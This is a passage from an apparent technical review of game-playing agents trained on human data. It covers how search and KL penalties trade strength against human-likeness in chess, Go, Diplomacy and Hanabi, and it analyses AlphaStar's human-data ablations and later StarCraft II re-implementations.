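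Jacob and colleagues note that the gap reverses for the weakest Maias, which, at low temperature, appear to outplay the people they copied. In the Lichess games, Maia performed at a rating of 1251 against players rated 1100.

The usual explanation is that a clone averages over many players, and their individual mistakes cancel out. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) analyses when this can happen. A clone trained on several players learns the average of their policies, so its expected reward at temperature 1 is the average of theirs and can't exceed the best player's. At low temperature, the clone takes something like a majority vote. Suppose ten players each find the best move in a position 60 per cent of the time and otherwise blunder, each in a different way. At temperature 1 the clone also blunders 40 per cent of the time, but near temperature zero it always plays the best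 move, because no single blunder is nearly as common. If six of the ten players always make the same mistake, however, the low-temperature clone always makes it too.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained three chess models on Lichess games, with player ratings capped at 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models learned only from written records of the moves. Near temperature zero, the first two played at about 1500, well above anyone in their data, while the third did no better than the players in its data. The researchers connect this to diversity, since choosing the most likely move works like a vote among the players, which helps only when the players differ. Models of this size may also have been unable to play much better than 1500 from text, whoever they copied.

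Averaging over many players can remove a blunder that one in ten of them makes, but it can't add calculation that the network is unable to do. This probably explains why clones of weak players play better than the people they copied, while clones of strong players play worse.

### Adding search to a clone in chess and Go

If clones of strong players lack calculation, looking ahead should make them both stronger and more like the people they copied. But McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that adding tree search with a standard engine's settings made Maia's predictions less accurate. Jacob and colleagues later tried a wider range of settings.

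The experiments used three Maia clones for chess and, for Go, a network trained on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014. Search ran for 50 steps per move, using the clone's probabilities as the prior and a value estimate learned from the same human games. The experiments varied the search constant c, where larger values keep the search closer to the clone. To measure strength, the clone with search played 1,000 games against the raw clone at each setting, with both sides at temperature 1.

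| Setting | Maia1100 accuracy | Maia1900 accuracy | Maia1900 wins against raw clone | Go accuracy | Go wins against raw clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no search | 51.1% | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| c = 10 | 51.2% | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| c = 5 | 51.3% | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| c = 2 | 50.8% | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| c = 1 | 49.5% | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
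| c = 0.5 | 47.4% | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

As c fell to 2, search made Maia1900 both stronger and better at predicting human moves. At c = 1, it won 92 per cent of games and still predicted human moves better than it did without search. At c = 0.5, it was stronger still but predicted human moves worse than without search. The Go results follow the same pattern.

The gain in accuracy is small, at most about one percentage point, though that is roughly ten times the standard error. Winning 88 per cent of games is a large gain in strength, corresponding to a lead of about 350 points by the Elo formula. That lead is over the agent's own raw clone and may not carry over in full to games with people, which Jacob and colleagues did not test.

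Search improved predictions most for players who were probably calculating themselves. Maia1100's accuracy rose by at most 0.2 points, and that gain required a larger c. Maia1900's best gain was about 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in games of 15 minutes with 15 seconds added per move, although the 2.2 has a standard error of about half a point. Log loss also improved, from 1.440 to 1.418 for Maia1900, so search brought the whole distribution of moves closer to human play.

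Search alone doesn't make a program play like a human. Jacob and colleagues also tested versions of KataGo, a Go program trained by self-play, that ranged from upper-amateur to superhuman strength. These versions chose the same move as the human player only 35 to 43 per cent of the time.

### Where the gap stands in 2026

Later clones predict people's moves much better. *Maia-2* (2024) replaces the Maia networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings into account, and it beats Maia1100 and Maia1900 at nearly every combination of ratings. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) goes further with Maia-3, whose network treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and also sees the previous seven positions. The table gives accuracy on a shared test set of 884,049 positions from blitz games, and the performance Zhang, Jacob and colleagues measured against people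 rated 2500.

| Program | Accuracy | Performance against players rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (version nearest the player's rating) | 51.6% | 2138 |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | – |
| Allie, no search | 55.7% | 2136 |
| Allie, 50 search steps per move | 55.9% | 2318 |
| Allie, search steps varied by position | 55.9% | 2528 |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | – |

Without search, Allie predicts people's moves four percentage points more accurately than Maia but performs no better against 2500-rated players, so better prediction doesn't necessarily make an agent stronger. Adding search brought Allie up to those players' level. The best version predicts how long a person would think about the position and searches in proportion, averaging 50 steps per move. Dividing the same computation equally among moves left Allie about 180 rating points short. Both versions use only policies and values learned from human games.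 Players still complained of late-game blunders, but they knew they were facing a program, which may have influenced their opinions.

It is unclear whether Maia-3 has narrowed the gap in strength when it plays without search. Monroe and colleagues report how accurately it predicts human moves, but they tested strength with separate networks of the same design, trained on an engine's self-play games. One of these outplayed earlier engine-trained networks, with neither side using search. This suggests that a clone's weakness comes from the games it copies as well as from its lack of search.

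Predicting the best players' moves also seems to require calculation. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) had Stockfish evaluate Maia-3's 16 most probable moves in each position, then trained a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities using the evaluations. For players rated above 3000 in blitz, this raised move-prediction accuracy from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent. An otherwise identical network without the evaluations barely improved on Maia-3. The evaluations helped most where the move Maia-3 rated most probable was a tactical mistake that the human had avoided.

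Carlson reports gains of under 1 per cent in log loss for players rated 2500 to 2800 and takes this as a sign that calculation matters only at the top. But in blitz games, which make up most of the data, the network received engine evaluations only for players rated 2800 and above. The small gains below that rating are therefore weak evidence about whether search would help there, and search helped at 1900 in Jacob and colleagues' tests. The Go version of the experiment is a fairer comparison because the network received evaluations at every level. They made no difference for strong amateurs and improved the log loss by about 2 per cent for professionals. The gain was much the same for professional games from 2014–15 and from 2025, so it can't simply come from players memorising the moves of modern engines.

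Usable human data is also scarce at the highest ratings. In the Lichess archive, between 76 and 98 per cent of the moves Carlson extracted for players rated above 3000 came from engine accounts or accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules, so a clone trained on these games without filtering would mostly copy computers. After removing these accounts, Carlson had 105 people left to test on.

### Diplomacy

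In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues used piKL-hedge, their search method that penalises departures from the clone's policy. They measured accuracy on the orders in 226 human games, and strength by playing one agent against six copies of the clone. A player's score is based on the square of its number of supply centres, divided by the sum of all players' squares, so a clone playing against six other clones would average 14.3 per cent.

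At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted people's moves as well as the clone did and scored 21.1 per cent, which Jacob and colleagues report as a 1.4 times improvement. With a smaller penalty, λ = 0.001, it scored 52.7 per cent. Without any penalty, the same search scored 46.5 per cent and was worse at predicting people's moves.

The gain in strength probably comes from predicting the other players better. The search has to guess what six opponents will order, and the penalty makes those guesses more human. This was particularly helpful in this test because the opponents were clones of people. When Jacob and colleagues filled the seven seats at random from a pool of eight agents, the advantage nearly vanished, with 32.9 per cent for λ = 0.001 against 31.3 per cent for an unregularised search.

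Unlike in chess and Go, no setting clearly predicted people's moves better than the raw clone did. This may be because the program searched only one turn ahead and judged the result with a learned value network, which is a poor imitation of how a good player plans an alliance.

### Hanabi

The full trade-off is easiest to see in Hanabi. Jacob and colleagues trained a clone on about 236,000 two-player games from a public website, in which people averaged 15.88 points out of 25. To choose an action, their search repeatedly samples the player's own hidden cards, plays each game out with the clone in both seats, and averages the final scores to get Q(a). It then weights each action by τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), the one-step solution given earlier. Rewards here are in points, so the useful values of λ are much larger than in Diplomacy.

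| λ | Accuracy | Score when sampling actions | Score when always taking the top action |
|---|---|---|---|
| the clone alone | 63.6% | 8.81 | 19.72 |
| 10 | no worse than the clone | 15.23 | 21.98 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 21.63 | 22.93 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 22.60 | 23.39 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.11 | 23.72 |
| 0 | 25.3% | 20.23 | 19.98 |

The first row shows that the same clone scores well below the humans it copied when it samples its actions, and well above them when it always takes its most probable action. A team that makes three invalid plays scores nothing, so occasionally sampling an improbable action can lose the whole game. Search is especially good at preventing such losses because it estimates very different values for safe and disastrous plays.

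At λ = 10, search raised the sampled score from 8.81 to 15.23 without reducing accuracy. From there down to 0.5, each reduction in λ raised the score further but lowered accuracy. Removing the penalty altogether lowered both. Jacob and colleagues suggest two reasons. The search assumes that the partner plays like the clone, but the partner is searching too, and without a penalty it can play very differently from the clone. The network that guesses hidden cards also learned from the clone's games, so it becomes less reliable as play moves away from them. When the hidden cards were calculated exactly, one player searching without a penalty scored 23.49, so some of the penalty's benefit comes from compensating for the network's errors.

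All these scores come from games in which both players were programs. Playing with live partners is a separate test.

### Conventions that clones lose

A copy can have high overall accuracy and still lack an entire human skill if that skill is rare. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, looked for such losses in Hanabi. For each card played, they calculate the probability that the play will fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Players who share conventions fail less often than these probabilities predict, and the convention gap is the difference averaged over many plays.

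One human convention, the finesse, is to hint at one card to get the partner to play another. In one form, the partner gets a colour hint about one card and immediately plays a different card that no hint has touched. Going only by the literal information in the hints, these plays in the human games had a 69.6 per cent chance of failing, but they failed 5.7 per cent of the time. The games came from a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so casual players would probably do worse.

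Fukushima and Puphal then trained a clone on 1,700 games from the same community. For comparison, they trained an otherwise identical clone on the same amount of play by a reward-trained agent that has its own conventions but hardly ever uses the finesse. The clone of human players kept the most common convention of treating a colour hint as an instruction to play the card it touched.

| Situation | Convention gap, people (percentage points) | Convention gap, their clone |
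|---|---|---|
| Colour hint on a different card | +61.3 | −5.7 |
| Number hint on a different card | +41.1 | −8.1 |
| Playing the newest card with no hint on it | +48.8 | −32.0 |
| Playing an older card with no hint on it | +43.2 | −17.6 |

A negative gap means the plays failed more often than expected from the literal hints. When the clone played its newest card without a hint, the play failed 95.5 per cent of the time. The clone had learned that people sometimes make such plays, but not when they make them.

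Fukushima and Puphal attribute the losses to the rarity of unhinged plays, each kind of which made up only about 1 per cent of the plays in the training games. The comparison clone largely kept its source's conventions, so the cloning method itself isn't the cause. When they trained that clone on more games, its correlation with its source across situations rose from 0.84 at 1,858 games to 0.97 at 20,000.

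Some of the collapse may be due to the clone's partner, however. The human clone scored zero in every game with a copy of itself, so Fukushima and Puphal paired it with the reward-trained agent, which rarely gives the kind of hint a finesse depends on. A clone that had learned the finesse perfectly could still fail with this partner by mistaking an ordinary hint for a finesse. The comparison clone doesn't rule this out, because it had copied an agent that doesn't use the convention either. Jacob and colleagues' clone learned from about 140 times as many games and may have kept more of the rare conventions, but neither study measured this.

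Losing the convention would barely lower the clone's accuracy score, because a clone that gets every move wrong in a situation that accounts for 1 per cent of moves loses only one percentage point. Search of the kind used in Hanabi wouldn't restore the convention either. It evaluates a hint by playing the game out with the clone as partner, and a clone that hasn't learned the finesse won't respond to one, so the hint appears worthless. The penalty makes this worse by discouraging an action to which the clone already assigns a low probability.

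### When strength and human-likeness rise together

Correcting a clone's mistakes makes it both stronger and more human-like when the people it copied would not have made them. A player rated 1900, for example, usually sees when a move loses a piece, so a search that steers the clone away from such moves also improves the imitation. This is why search improves prediction of human moves most for strong players, professionals and slower games.

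Imitation and game reward conflict once the agent begins to correct mistakes that people make. Players rated 1100 miss a great deal, so Maia1100 became less accurate at predicting their moves almost as soon as search had much influence over it. The conflict arises later for Maia1900, when search finds moves that a player of that rating would overlook. Lowering the temperature causes the same conflict, but accuracy doesn't reveal it. A clone that always plays its most probable move no longer makes the occasional blunders that make a weak player a suitable opponent for another weak player.

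An agent with no penalty for departing from human play can become both stronger and more human-like if it moves closer to how people play. This happened in Diplomacy and Hanabi, where the value of an action depends on what other players do, so the search needs to predict their play well. In the chess and Go tests, which have one opponent and no hidden information, strength rose steadily as the weight on the human prior fell. A designer who wants only to win at chess therefore has little reason to keep an agent close to human play during games.

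## AlphaStar with its human data removed one component at a time

AlphaStar's designers wanted the agent to win at StarCraft II, but they also kept training it to play like humans. To measure the effect, Vinyals and colleagues trained versions of the agent with less and less human data. The version with none was weaker than the game's Very Easy built-in opponent. A version that first learned to imitate human players and then trained on game reward alone was only slightly stronger than the version trained only to imitate. Most of the improvement over imitation alone appeared only when the agent also kept learning from human play during reward training.

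### The imitation stage

The human data consisted of 971,000 replays, which are complete recordings of matches. The players were all in the top 22 per cent, with ratings above 3,500 on MMR, the game's Elo-like rating scale. Vinyals and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of the game's three races, Terran, Protoss and Zerg, which have different units and need different strategies.

A StarCraft action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before observing the game again. These choices allow about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. AlphaStar's network makes them one after another, each depending on the ones before. Imitation trains it to predict every choice a human player made.

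Vinyals and colleagues describe the training signal as the KL divergence between the human action and the network's output. A replay contains only one action at each moment, so the human distribution gives that action a probability of 1, and the divergence reduces to

1 · ln( 1/π(a) ) = −ln π(a),

which is the log loss that ordinary clones minimise. Suppose the network gives the player's type of action a probability of 0.5, the right units 0.4 and the right target 0.1. The three losses are 0.69, 0.92 and 2.30. They add up to 3.91, which is also the loss for a whole action with a probability of 0.02. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a later study of learning StarCraft from recorded games alone, uses the same procedure with seven choices per action.

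The policy also receives the strategy statistic z, which summarizes one human game. It contains the build order (the first 20 buildings and units the player constructed) and a list of the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that appeared at any point in the game. During imitation, z describes the game that the network is learning to predict. Two players may have identical bases after three minutes even though one is heading for air units and the other for a ground attack. Given z, the network can learn each plan separately instead of a blend of what the two players did next.

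Vinyals and colleagues blanked z 10 per cent of the time, so the network also learned to play without a plan. This mattered because the agents that later played against people received no z.

After training on all the replays, Vinyals and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200. This raised its win rate against the built-in Elite opponent from 87 to 96 per cent in Protoss-versus-Protoss games. *AlphaStar Unplugged* explains the order of training. Better players make better examples, but they are few, and a network trained only on their games generalises poorly. Training on all the games, then on the best ones at a lower learning rate, generalises better than training on either set alone. Because the fine-tuning set contains only wins, the game's reward already influences the agent at this stage.

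DeepMind rated the Elite opponent at around the level of a human in Gold, the third-lowest of seven leagues, so beating it is a low bar. On Battle.net, the game's official online matchmaking service, the fine-tuned clones averaged 3,699 MMR, above 84 per cent of human players. That is impressive for imitation alone, but it is 2,500 points below the weakest players in the fine-tuning games. By the formula that predicts ladder results from ratings, those players would beat the clones practically every time. In StarCraft, as in chess and Go, clones of strong players are weaker than the players they imitate.

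Some of the shortfall depends on the network that does the copying. Vinyals and colleagues started from a baseline network, added one component at a time, and measured how often each clone beat the Elite opponent. The baseline won no games. Letting the network choose its own delay between actions raised the win rate to 7 per cent, and a component for picking units out of a list raised it to 36 per cent. A transformer, which compares every unit with every other, raised it to 71 per cent, and connections that combine information about units with information about the map raised it to 87 per cent. Cloning theory assumes that some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the player, and these results suggest that a poorly designed network can fall far short of this.

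### How human data enters reward training

In the next stage, AlphaStar's agents play one another and learn from the results. The training algorithm uses a value function, a network output that learns to predict the game's result from the current situation, to estimate whether an action led to a better or worse situation than expected. Each agent starts with the clone's parameters, and two other components keep human play in the training signal throughout.

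The first is a penalty for departing from the supervised policy, which is the frozen clone. In outline, reward training minimises

loss = (terms for winning) + (terms for pseudo-rewards) + λ · D − (bonus for randomness),

where D is the KL divergence between the agent and the supervised policy, and λ is the penalty weight. The bonus for randomness is a standard device that stops a policy from settling on one action too early.

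The penalty is a term in the loss, and the value functions predict only the result and the pseudo-rewards, so the agent is apparently penalized for each departure only when it makes it. Small penalties therefore can't add up over a match and outweigh its result. At each decision, the agent weighs only the immediate penalty against the effect on its chance of winning. Most clicks in StarCraft have almost no effect. If λ is 0.01 and one action improves the expected result by 0.001 over another, the agent's odds of choosing the better action are only about 10 per cent higher than the human odds. If the improvement is 0.05, the reward outweighs most human habits.

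Vinyals and colleagues do not give the value of λ or the direction of the divergence in their article, but refer readers to supplementary pseudocode. *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* (2021) describes a scaled-down version built from that pseudocode. DeepMind calls the technique a form of distillation, which usually means training one network on another's action probabilities. That corresponds to D(τ ‖ π), where τ is the supervised policy and π is the agent. This direction would suit the stated aim of preserving varied human play, since it penalises an agent for dropping things people do. *Faynt* (2026) describes an agent for the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee that uses both directions. Its training began with a weight of 0.1 in one direction, then continued with 0.003 in each.

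The other component is a set of pseudo-rewards for following a strategy. Before a game, the training program samples a z from the human data and gives it to the agent. One pseudo-reward compares the agent's build order with the human one by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one list into the other. If the human built four Protoss buildings, a pylon, a gateway, an assimilator and a cybernetics core, and the agent left out the assimilator, the edit distance is 1. The rest of z has no order, so Vinyals and colleagues compare it by Hamming distance, the number of entries on which two checklists disagree. If the human game included Stalkers and Void Rays and the agent built Stalkers and Zealots, the Hamming distance is 2.

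Such rewards help agents learn air-unit strategies, which lose more games when half-learned than when not attempted. In a master's thesis, David Choi (2020), one of AlphaStar's lead designers, gives the example of the Banshee, an air unit that can turn invisible and harass opponents who lack the right defences. It works only if the player scouts, constructs a series of buildings, researches the cloak and handles the unit well. With a pseudo-reward for the build order, an agent is rewarded for making the right buildings even while it still loses with the unit. It also gets practice in controlling Banshees, and at that stage small improvements start to win games.

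A pseudo-reward constrains the agent's plan but leaves it free to move its units in ways no person would, whereas the penalty applies to every action, including unit handling. Each type of pseudo-reward is active only 25 per cent of the time, which limits how often the agent has to choose between following the plan and winning.

Each reward has its own value function and loss. This presumably keeps the pseudo-rewards from interfering with the prediction of victory, since a single value function would have to predict a total that changes whenever a pseudo-reward switches on or off.

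In some games the agent trains without z and chooses its own strategy. Without these games, it would learn to carry out a strategy but not to choose one. Vinyals and colleagues used this unconditional policy on Battle.net's ranked ladder.

### Human play in the league

Human data also influenced the opponents. AlphaStar trained in a league, a growing pool of agents that included frozen copies of earlier ones. Three main agents, one for each race, learned to beat every agent in the pool. Three main exploiters trained against the current main agents to find their weaknesses, and six league exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the pool could beat. The league produced almost 900 players in 44 days.

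Exploiters regularly reset to the supervised policy, but main agents never do. A main exploiter resets once it beats all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or after 4 × 10⁹ training steps, which take about 22 hours at the system's normal speed. A league exploiter has a 25 per cent chance of resetting each time it adds a copy of itself to the pool.

The resets encourage variety. An exploiter that has perfected one surprise attack would probably keep refining it, while a fresh clone can draw on the full range of human strategies and may find another weakness. During training, exploiters quickly tried many combinations of units, and the main agents changed theirs more slowly.

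In a smaller test, adding exploiters raised the main agents' rating by 284 Elo, from 1,540 with main agents alone to 1,693 with main exploiters and 1,824 with league exploiters as well. Vinyals and colleagues tested only exploiters that reset to a clone, so the gain may come partly from human data and partly from facing opponents that look for weaknesses.

### The ablation

To isolate the role of human data, Vinyals and colleagues used a reduced setup. All games were between two Protoss players on one map, Kairos Junction. Training lasted 10¹⁰ steps, which take a little over two days at the normal speed, about a nineteenth of the full run. There were no exploiters, and main agents played half their games against themselves and half against past versions, favoring those that were harder to beat.

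They rated each version over 11,000 games against a fixed set of opponents. On this scale, a bot that never acts scores 0, the built-in Very Easy bot scores 418, and the built-in Elite bot scores 603.

| Version | Test Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Reward training with no human data | 149 | – |
| Imitation alone | 936 | – |
| Reward training from the clone's parameters | 1,020 | 84 |
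| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 | 380 |
| The same, with the penalty and z | 1,540 | 140 |

The clone scored almost 800 points higher than any agent trained on reward without human data. Reward training that started from the clone added 84 points. With the same amount of training, adding the penalty raised the gain to 464 points, and adding z as well raised it to 604. Using the human data only as a starting point produced about a seventh of that gain.

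Either the narrowing of strategy that DeepMind describes or the forgetting that Wołczyk and colleagues describe would explain this small gain. The ablation measures only final strength, so it can't separate the two explanations. Counting the kinds of units each version built would have helped.

The size of each gain depends on the order in which the components were added. Vinyals and colleagues added the penalty to an agent without z, then added z to an agent that already had the penalty. Both components keep human strategies in use, so part of the gain from whichever is added first could probably have come from the other. A version with z and no penalty would have shown how much they overlap. No row has the penalty without the clone's parameters either, so it is unclear whether the penalty could have helped an agent starting from scratch catch up.

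The test also compares a single, unstated penalty weight with zero. It shows that some pull towards human play is better than none at this scale, but not whether half or ten times that weight would have been better, or whether the weight should shrink as the agent improves.

Rating gaps convert only roughly into win rates. The article treats two conversions as roughly equal, 1/(1 + e^(−gap/400)) and one based on the normal curve, but for a gap of 380 points they give win rates of 72 and 83 per cent. Neither matches a direct measurement well. The clone is rated 333 points above the Elite opponent, which implies winning 70 or 80 per cent of games, but it won 87 per cent before fine-tuning and 96 per cent after. One reason is that StarCraft strategies beat each other in cycles, which a single rating per player can't represent. In the full league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million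 rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter.

Each rating is based on 11,000 games, so chance in the games probably accounts for only a few points in the upper rows. Two training runs with identical settings can also end at different strengths, and the article gives only one rating per version. This variation is unlikely to explain a gap of 380 points, but it could explain the 84 points from reward training alone.

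### What the test opponents had learned

The fixed set contained 57 Protoss agents, all produced by the same method. Seventeen had each learned one hand-picked strategy, such as a cannon rush or an early attack with flying units. The other 40 were the first 20 main agents and the first 20 league exploiters from a full league run, which were weaker than the later ones. All 57 had started as clones of human players.

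A low rating in this test can therefore mean that an agent plays badly, or that it has never faced human-style strategies. The first explanation is much more likely for the version with no human data. Its rating of 149 corresponds, by the article's conversions, to winning about 60 to 65 per cent of games against a bot that does nothing. Winning those games only requires destroying the bot's buildings, so an agent that often fails to do it is weak against any opponent.

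The bias is harder to rule out in the upper rows. The agent with the penalty stays close to the policy from which its test opponents were derived, so it keeps practising their strategies and the replies to them. An agent without the penalty may have moved to strategies that work well against its own copies. It could lose to an unusual human rush that it had stopped preparing for, yet do better than expected from its rating against opponents with no human background. It is unknown how much of the 380-point gain comes from this bias.

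The bias is acceptable if the aim is to beat people, since people will use those strategies. Vinyals and colleagues wanted robust behaviour against likely human play, and their test measures something close to that. It is less good at measuring whether human data helps an agent find the strongest possible play. Testing each version against programs that had never seen human games, or on the ladder, would have separated the two questions.

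### More training

The ablation measures each version after 10¹⁰ steps, and an agent without human data might need longer. DeepMind makes the stronger claim that even with a strong self-play method and a diverse league, an agent would have almost no chance of developing successful strategies without some prior knowledge. The rating of 149 supports this claim for two days of training, but it can't show that the claim holds for longer training. OpenAI Five, which used no human games, trained for ten months, though its designers rewarded it for intermediate achievements as well as for winning.

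The penalty's advantage might also grow or shrink with more training. After 44 days the agent's own value estimates are much better and it needs less guidance from human data, so a fixed penalty could end up doing more harm than good. But an agent without the penalty may go on dropping strategies and fall further behind. Ratings taken at several points during training would show whether the gap was widening or closing.

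With nine race combinations instead of one, and several maps, an agent also has more strategies to lose, which might raise z's contribution above 140 points. Exploiters might have the opposite effect, because opponents that punish a narrow agent give it a reason to stay versatile even without a penalty.

### Allowing more actions

AlphaStar may issue at most 22 actions in any five seconds. Vinyals and colleagues set this limit for fairness to human players, then varied it in the reduced setup to see its effect. All the versions in this test had all the human-data components.

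| Action limit, compared with AlphaStar's | Test Elo |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| none | 1,392 |

Halving the limit on action rate barely lowered the agent's rating, but removing it lowered the rating by 148 points, about as much as removing z. An agent with no limit can still act at the slower rate, so removing the limit doesn't rule out any way of playing. Training must have led the faster agents to a worse way of playing.

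Vinyals and colleagues guess that the faster agents learned fine control at the expense of varied strategy. This is plausible, because every extra action is another chance to win a fight by moving a unit slightly better. If they are right, the penalty and pseudo-rewards, at the weights used, didn't fully prevent the loss of variety they were meant to prevent. But the article doesn't report how the faster agents' strategies differed.

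A simpler explanation may be that faster agents take more steps in each game, so a budget of 10¹⁰ steps covers fewer games and gives them fewer results to learn from. Their test opponents had also trained under the normal limit, so the faster agents met a style of play in the test that they had not met in training. Comparing the versions after an equal number of games would check the first explanation.

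### Components unrelated to human data

Vinyals and colleagues called their use of human data critical, but several parts of the design unrelated to that data were also critical. During training, the value function receives both players' information, including what is hidden from the agent. An agent trained against a fixed set of opponents won 82 per cent of its games with this extra information and 22 per cent without it.

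The policy update rule also mattered. AlphaStar learns partly from games played by an earlier version of itself, so the update has to correct for the difference between the old and current policies. With a standard correction, the agent won 49 per cent of games. A better way of training the value function raised this to 73 per cent.

Adding a method called the upgoing policy update, in which the agent imitates its own better play, brought it to 82 per cent. Where a stretch of play went better than the value function predicted, training makes the actions in it more probable. Where an action was worse than average, training replaces what followed with the value function's estimate, so that one blunder doesn't count against the good moves before it. Unlike human replays, the update only reinforces the best of what the agent already does, so it can't teach the Banshee strategy to an agent that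 has never come close to it.

The choice of training opponents affected Elo and performance against past versions differently. An agent that played only its current self reached 1,519 Elo, close to the standard mixture's 1,540. But in its worst match-up with a past version of itself, it won an average of 46 per cent of games over training, compared with 71 per cent for the mixture. An agent that played all past versions equally often averaged 69 per cent on the same measure but reached only 1,143 Elo. Pure self-play looks nearly as good as the mixture on Elo alone, which is another reason to treat small differences in the human-data table with care.

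### Results against people

Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar on Battle.net under anonymous accounts, against players who had opted in to the experiment. The agents saw the game through a camera view like a person's and kept to the action limit. The clone for each race played 30 games. After 44 days of league training, the final agents also played 30 games each, starting from the ratings that the half-trained agents had earned in an earlier test.

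| Race | Clone's MMR | Final agent's MMR | Final agent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 18 of 30 |
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 25 of 30 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 18 of 30 |

All three final agents reached Grandmaster, the highest league, and ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players. On average, they were rated about 2,350 points higher than the clones. After 27 days of training, the agents were already in the top 0.5 per cent, although Vinyals and colleagues stopped that test while the ratings were still rising, because players had identified the accounts.

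By the formula Vinyals and colleagues used, an agent that wins 18 of 30 games has a rating with a standard error of about 130 points, so the 227-point gap between the final Protoss and Terran agents could easily be chance. The gain from reward training is far too large to be chance. Terran, the strongest clone, started 340 points ahead of Protoss but finished behind it, which hints that what happens in reward training matters more than a modest advantage in the clone.

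These results show how much the whole method improves on imitation. They don't show how much the human data contributed, since no version without the penalty or without z played on the ladder. They also don't show how the agents would perform against people who had studied them, because opponents met them anonymously and usually only once.

The final agents were strong but did not play much like people. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, a professional player, called the gameplay "unimaginably unusual" and credited AlphaStar with strategies and a style entirely its own. The penalty evidently left room for large departures from human play. AlphaStar kept some human habits in the mechanics of play. Its interface let it select units anywhere on the map and aim more precisely than people can outside the camera view, but it seemed not to exploit these advantages. Vinyals and colleagues attribute this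 to its human prior. An earlier version, which beat two professionals 5–0 each in December 2018 under looser conditions, averaged about 280 actions per minute, against 390 for one of them, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. DeepMind attributed the lower rate partly to the agent having started from human replays.

Using the method for another game requires a large archive of human matches, and Vinyals and colleagues note that choosing what to include in z took knowledge of StarCraft. The method also needs a great deal of computing, since each of the league's twelve agents trained on 32 of Google's specialised AI chips for 44 days. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a later StarCraft agent that also begins by imitating human replays, has about a seventh as many parameters as AlphaStar.

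## Attempts to repeat AlphaStar's method with less computing power

Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar's human-data components at one small training budget and with one penalty weight. Re-implementations by other teams can show whether the same mixture of imitation and reward works with far less computing power. A smaller scale could shift the best balance in either direction. With fewer training games, an agent's estimates of which actions win are less reliable, so it should lean more on human play. But a team with less hardware usually trains a smaller network, which copies people less well, and a strong pull towards a poor copy can hold an agent back.

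Three teams rebuilt the whole method, from imitation to a league of agents. The Chinese company Tencent built TStarBot-X. *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes StarCraft Commander, an agent from the Beijing company inspir.ai. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents ROA-Star, built by a second Tencent team. To save computation, each team trained its league on mirror matches of one race on a single map.

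| | TStarBot-X | SCC | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Zerg | Terran | Protoss |
| Human replays | 309,571 | 105,034 | 120,938 |
| Clone's wins against the Elite opponent | 90% | 97% | 90% |
| Training steps per second, one main agent | about 6,700 | about 800 | about 11,000 |
| Days of league training | 57 | 58 | 50 |

AlphaStar's main agents each processed about 50,000 steps per second for 44 days. Across the whole league, TStarBot-X consumed training data at 1/30 of AlphaStar's speed and generated it at 1/73. The two ratios differ because TStarBot-X used each piece of data about five times, while AlphaStar used it twice.

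### Getting a good clone

TStarBot-X first trained a clone on unmodified replays, and the clone beat the Elite opponent in 68 per cent of games. Much of the time, StarCraft players wait or issue a general-purpose command whose meaning depends on the target. A decision that shapes the whole game, such as upgrading the main building to unlock new units, may occur once among thousands of actions. Log loss counts every action equally, so training does little to make the clone get the rare ones right.

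The designers corrected this with importance sampling, which changes how much each kind of action counts in training. They cut the weight of waiting to a fifth and that of the general-purpose command to a quarter. An action that appeared less than once per replay on average got a weight equal to the number of replays divided by its number of occurrences, capped at 10, so one that players took 100,000 times would count about three times as much as before. Because the network has a memory, the designers sampled whole stretches of play rather than single actions, favouring stretches with a high total weight.

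This raised the win rate from 68 to 85 per cent. Fine-tuning on 1,500 replays with at least one player rated above 6,200 brought it to 90 per cent. The reweighted clone presumably takes some actions more or less often than people do, so it plays better but imitates them less faithfully. The same clone then serves as the anchor policy.

The skill of the recorded players mattered more than the number of replays. Wang and colleagues trained clones on 4,638, 15,579 and 105,034 replays, and all three reached peak win rates slightly above 70 per cent against the Elite opponent, although the one with the least data soon got worse, probably from overfitting. A clone trained on 17,173 replays from players rated above 5,300 won about 85 per cent of its games, ten percentage points more than one trained on a similar number of ordinary replays. The largest set helped only when each training update used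 more data at once.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar Unplugged* found that training on a tenth of its 2.8 million recorded episodes, each one player's side of a game, gave nearly the same win rate as training on all of them. Keeping only players rated above 6,000 left 64,894 episodes and lowered the clone's win rate against the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat from 84 to 65 per cent. Keeping only those players' wins lowered it to 51 per cent. These results are compatible with SCC's if skilled examples help when the number of games is equal but cannot make up for a large loss of data. It is still odd that SCC managed with so few games, though one reason may be that DeepMind's clone had to play all three races on ten maps with a single network.

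### Copying the league directly

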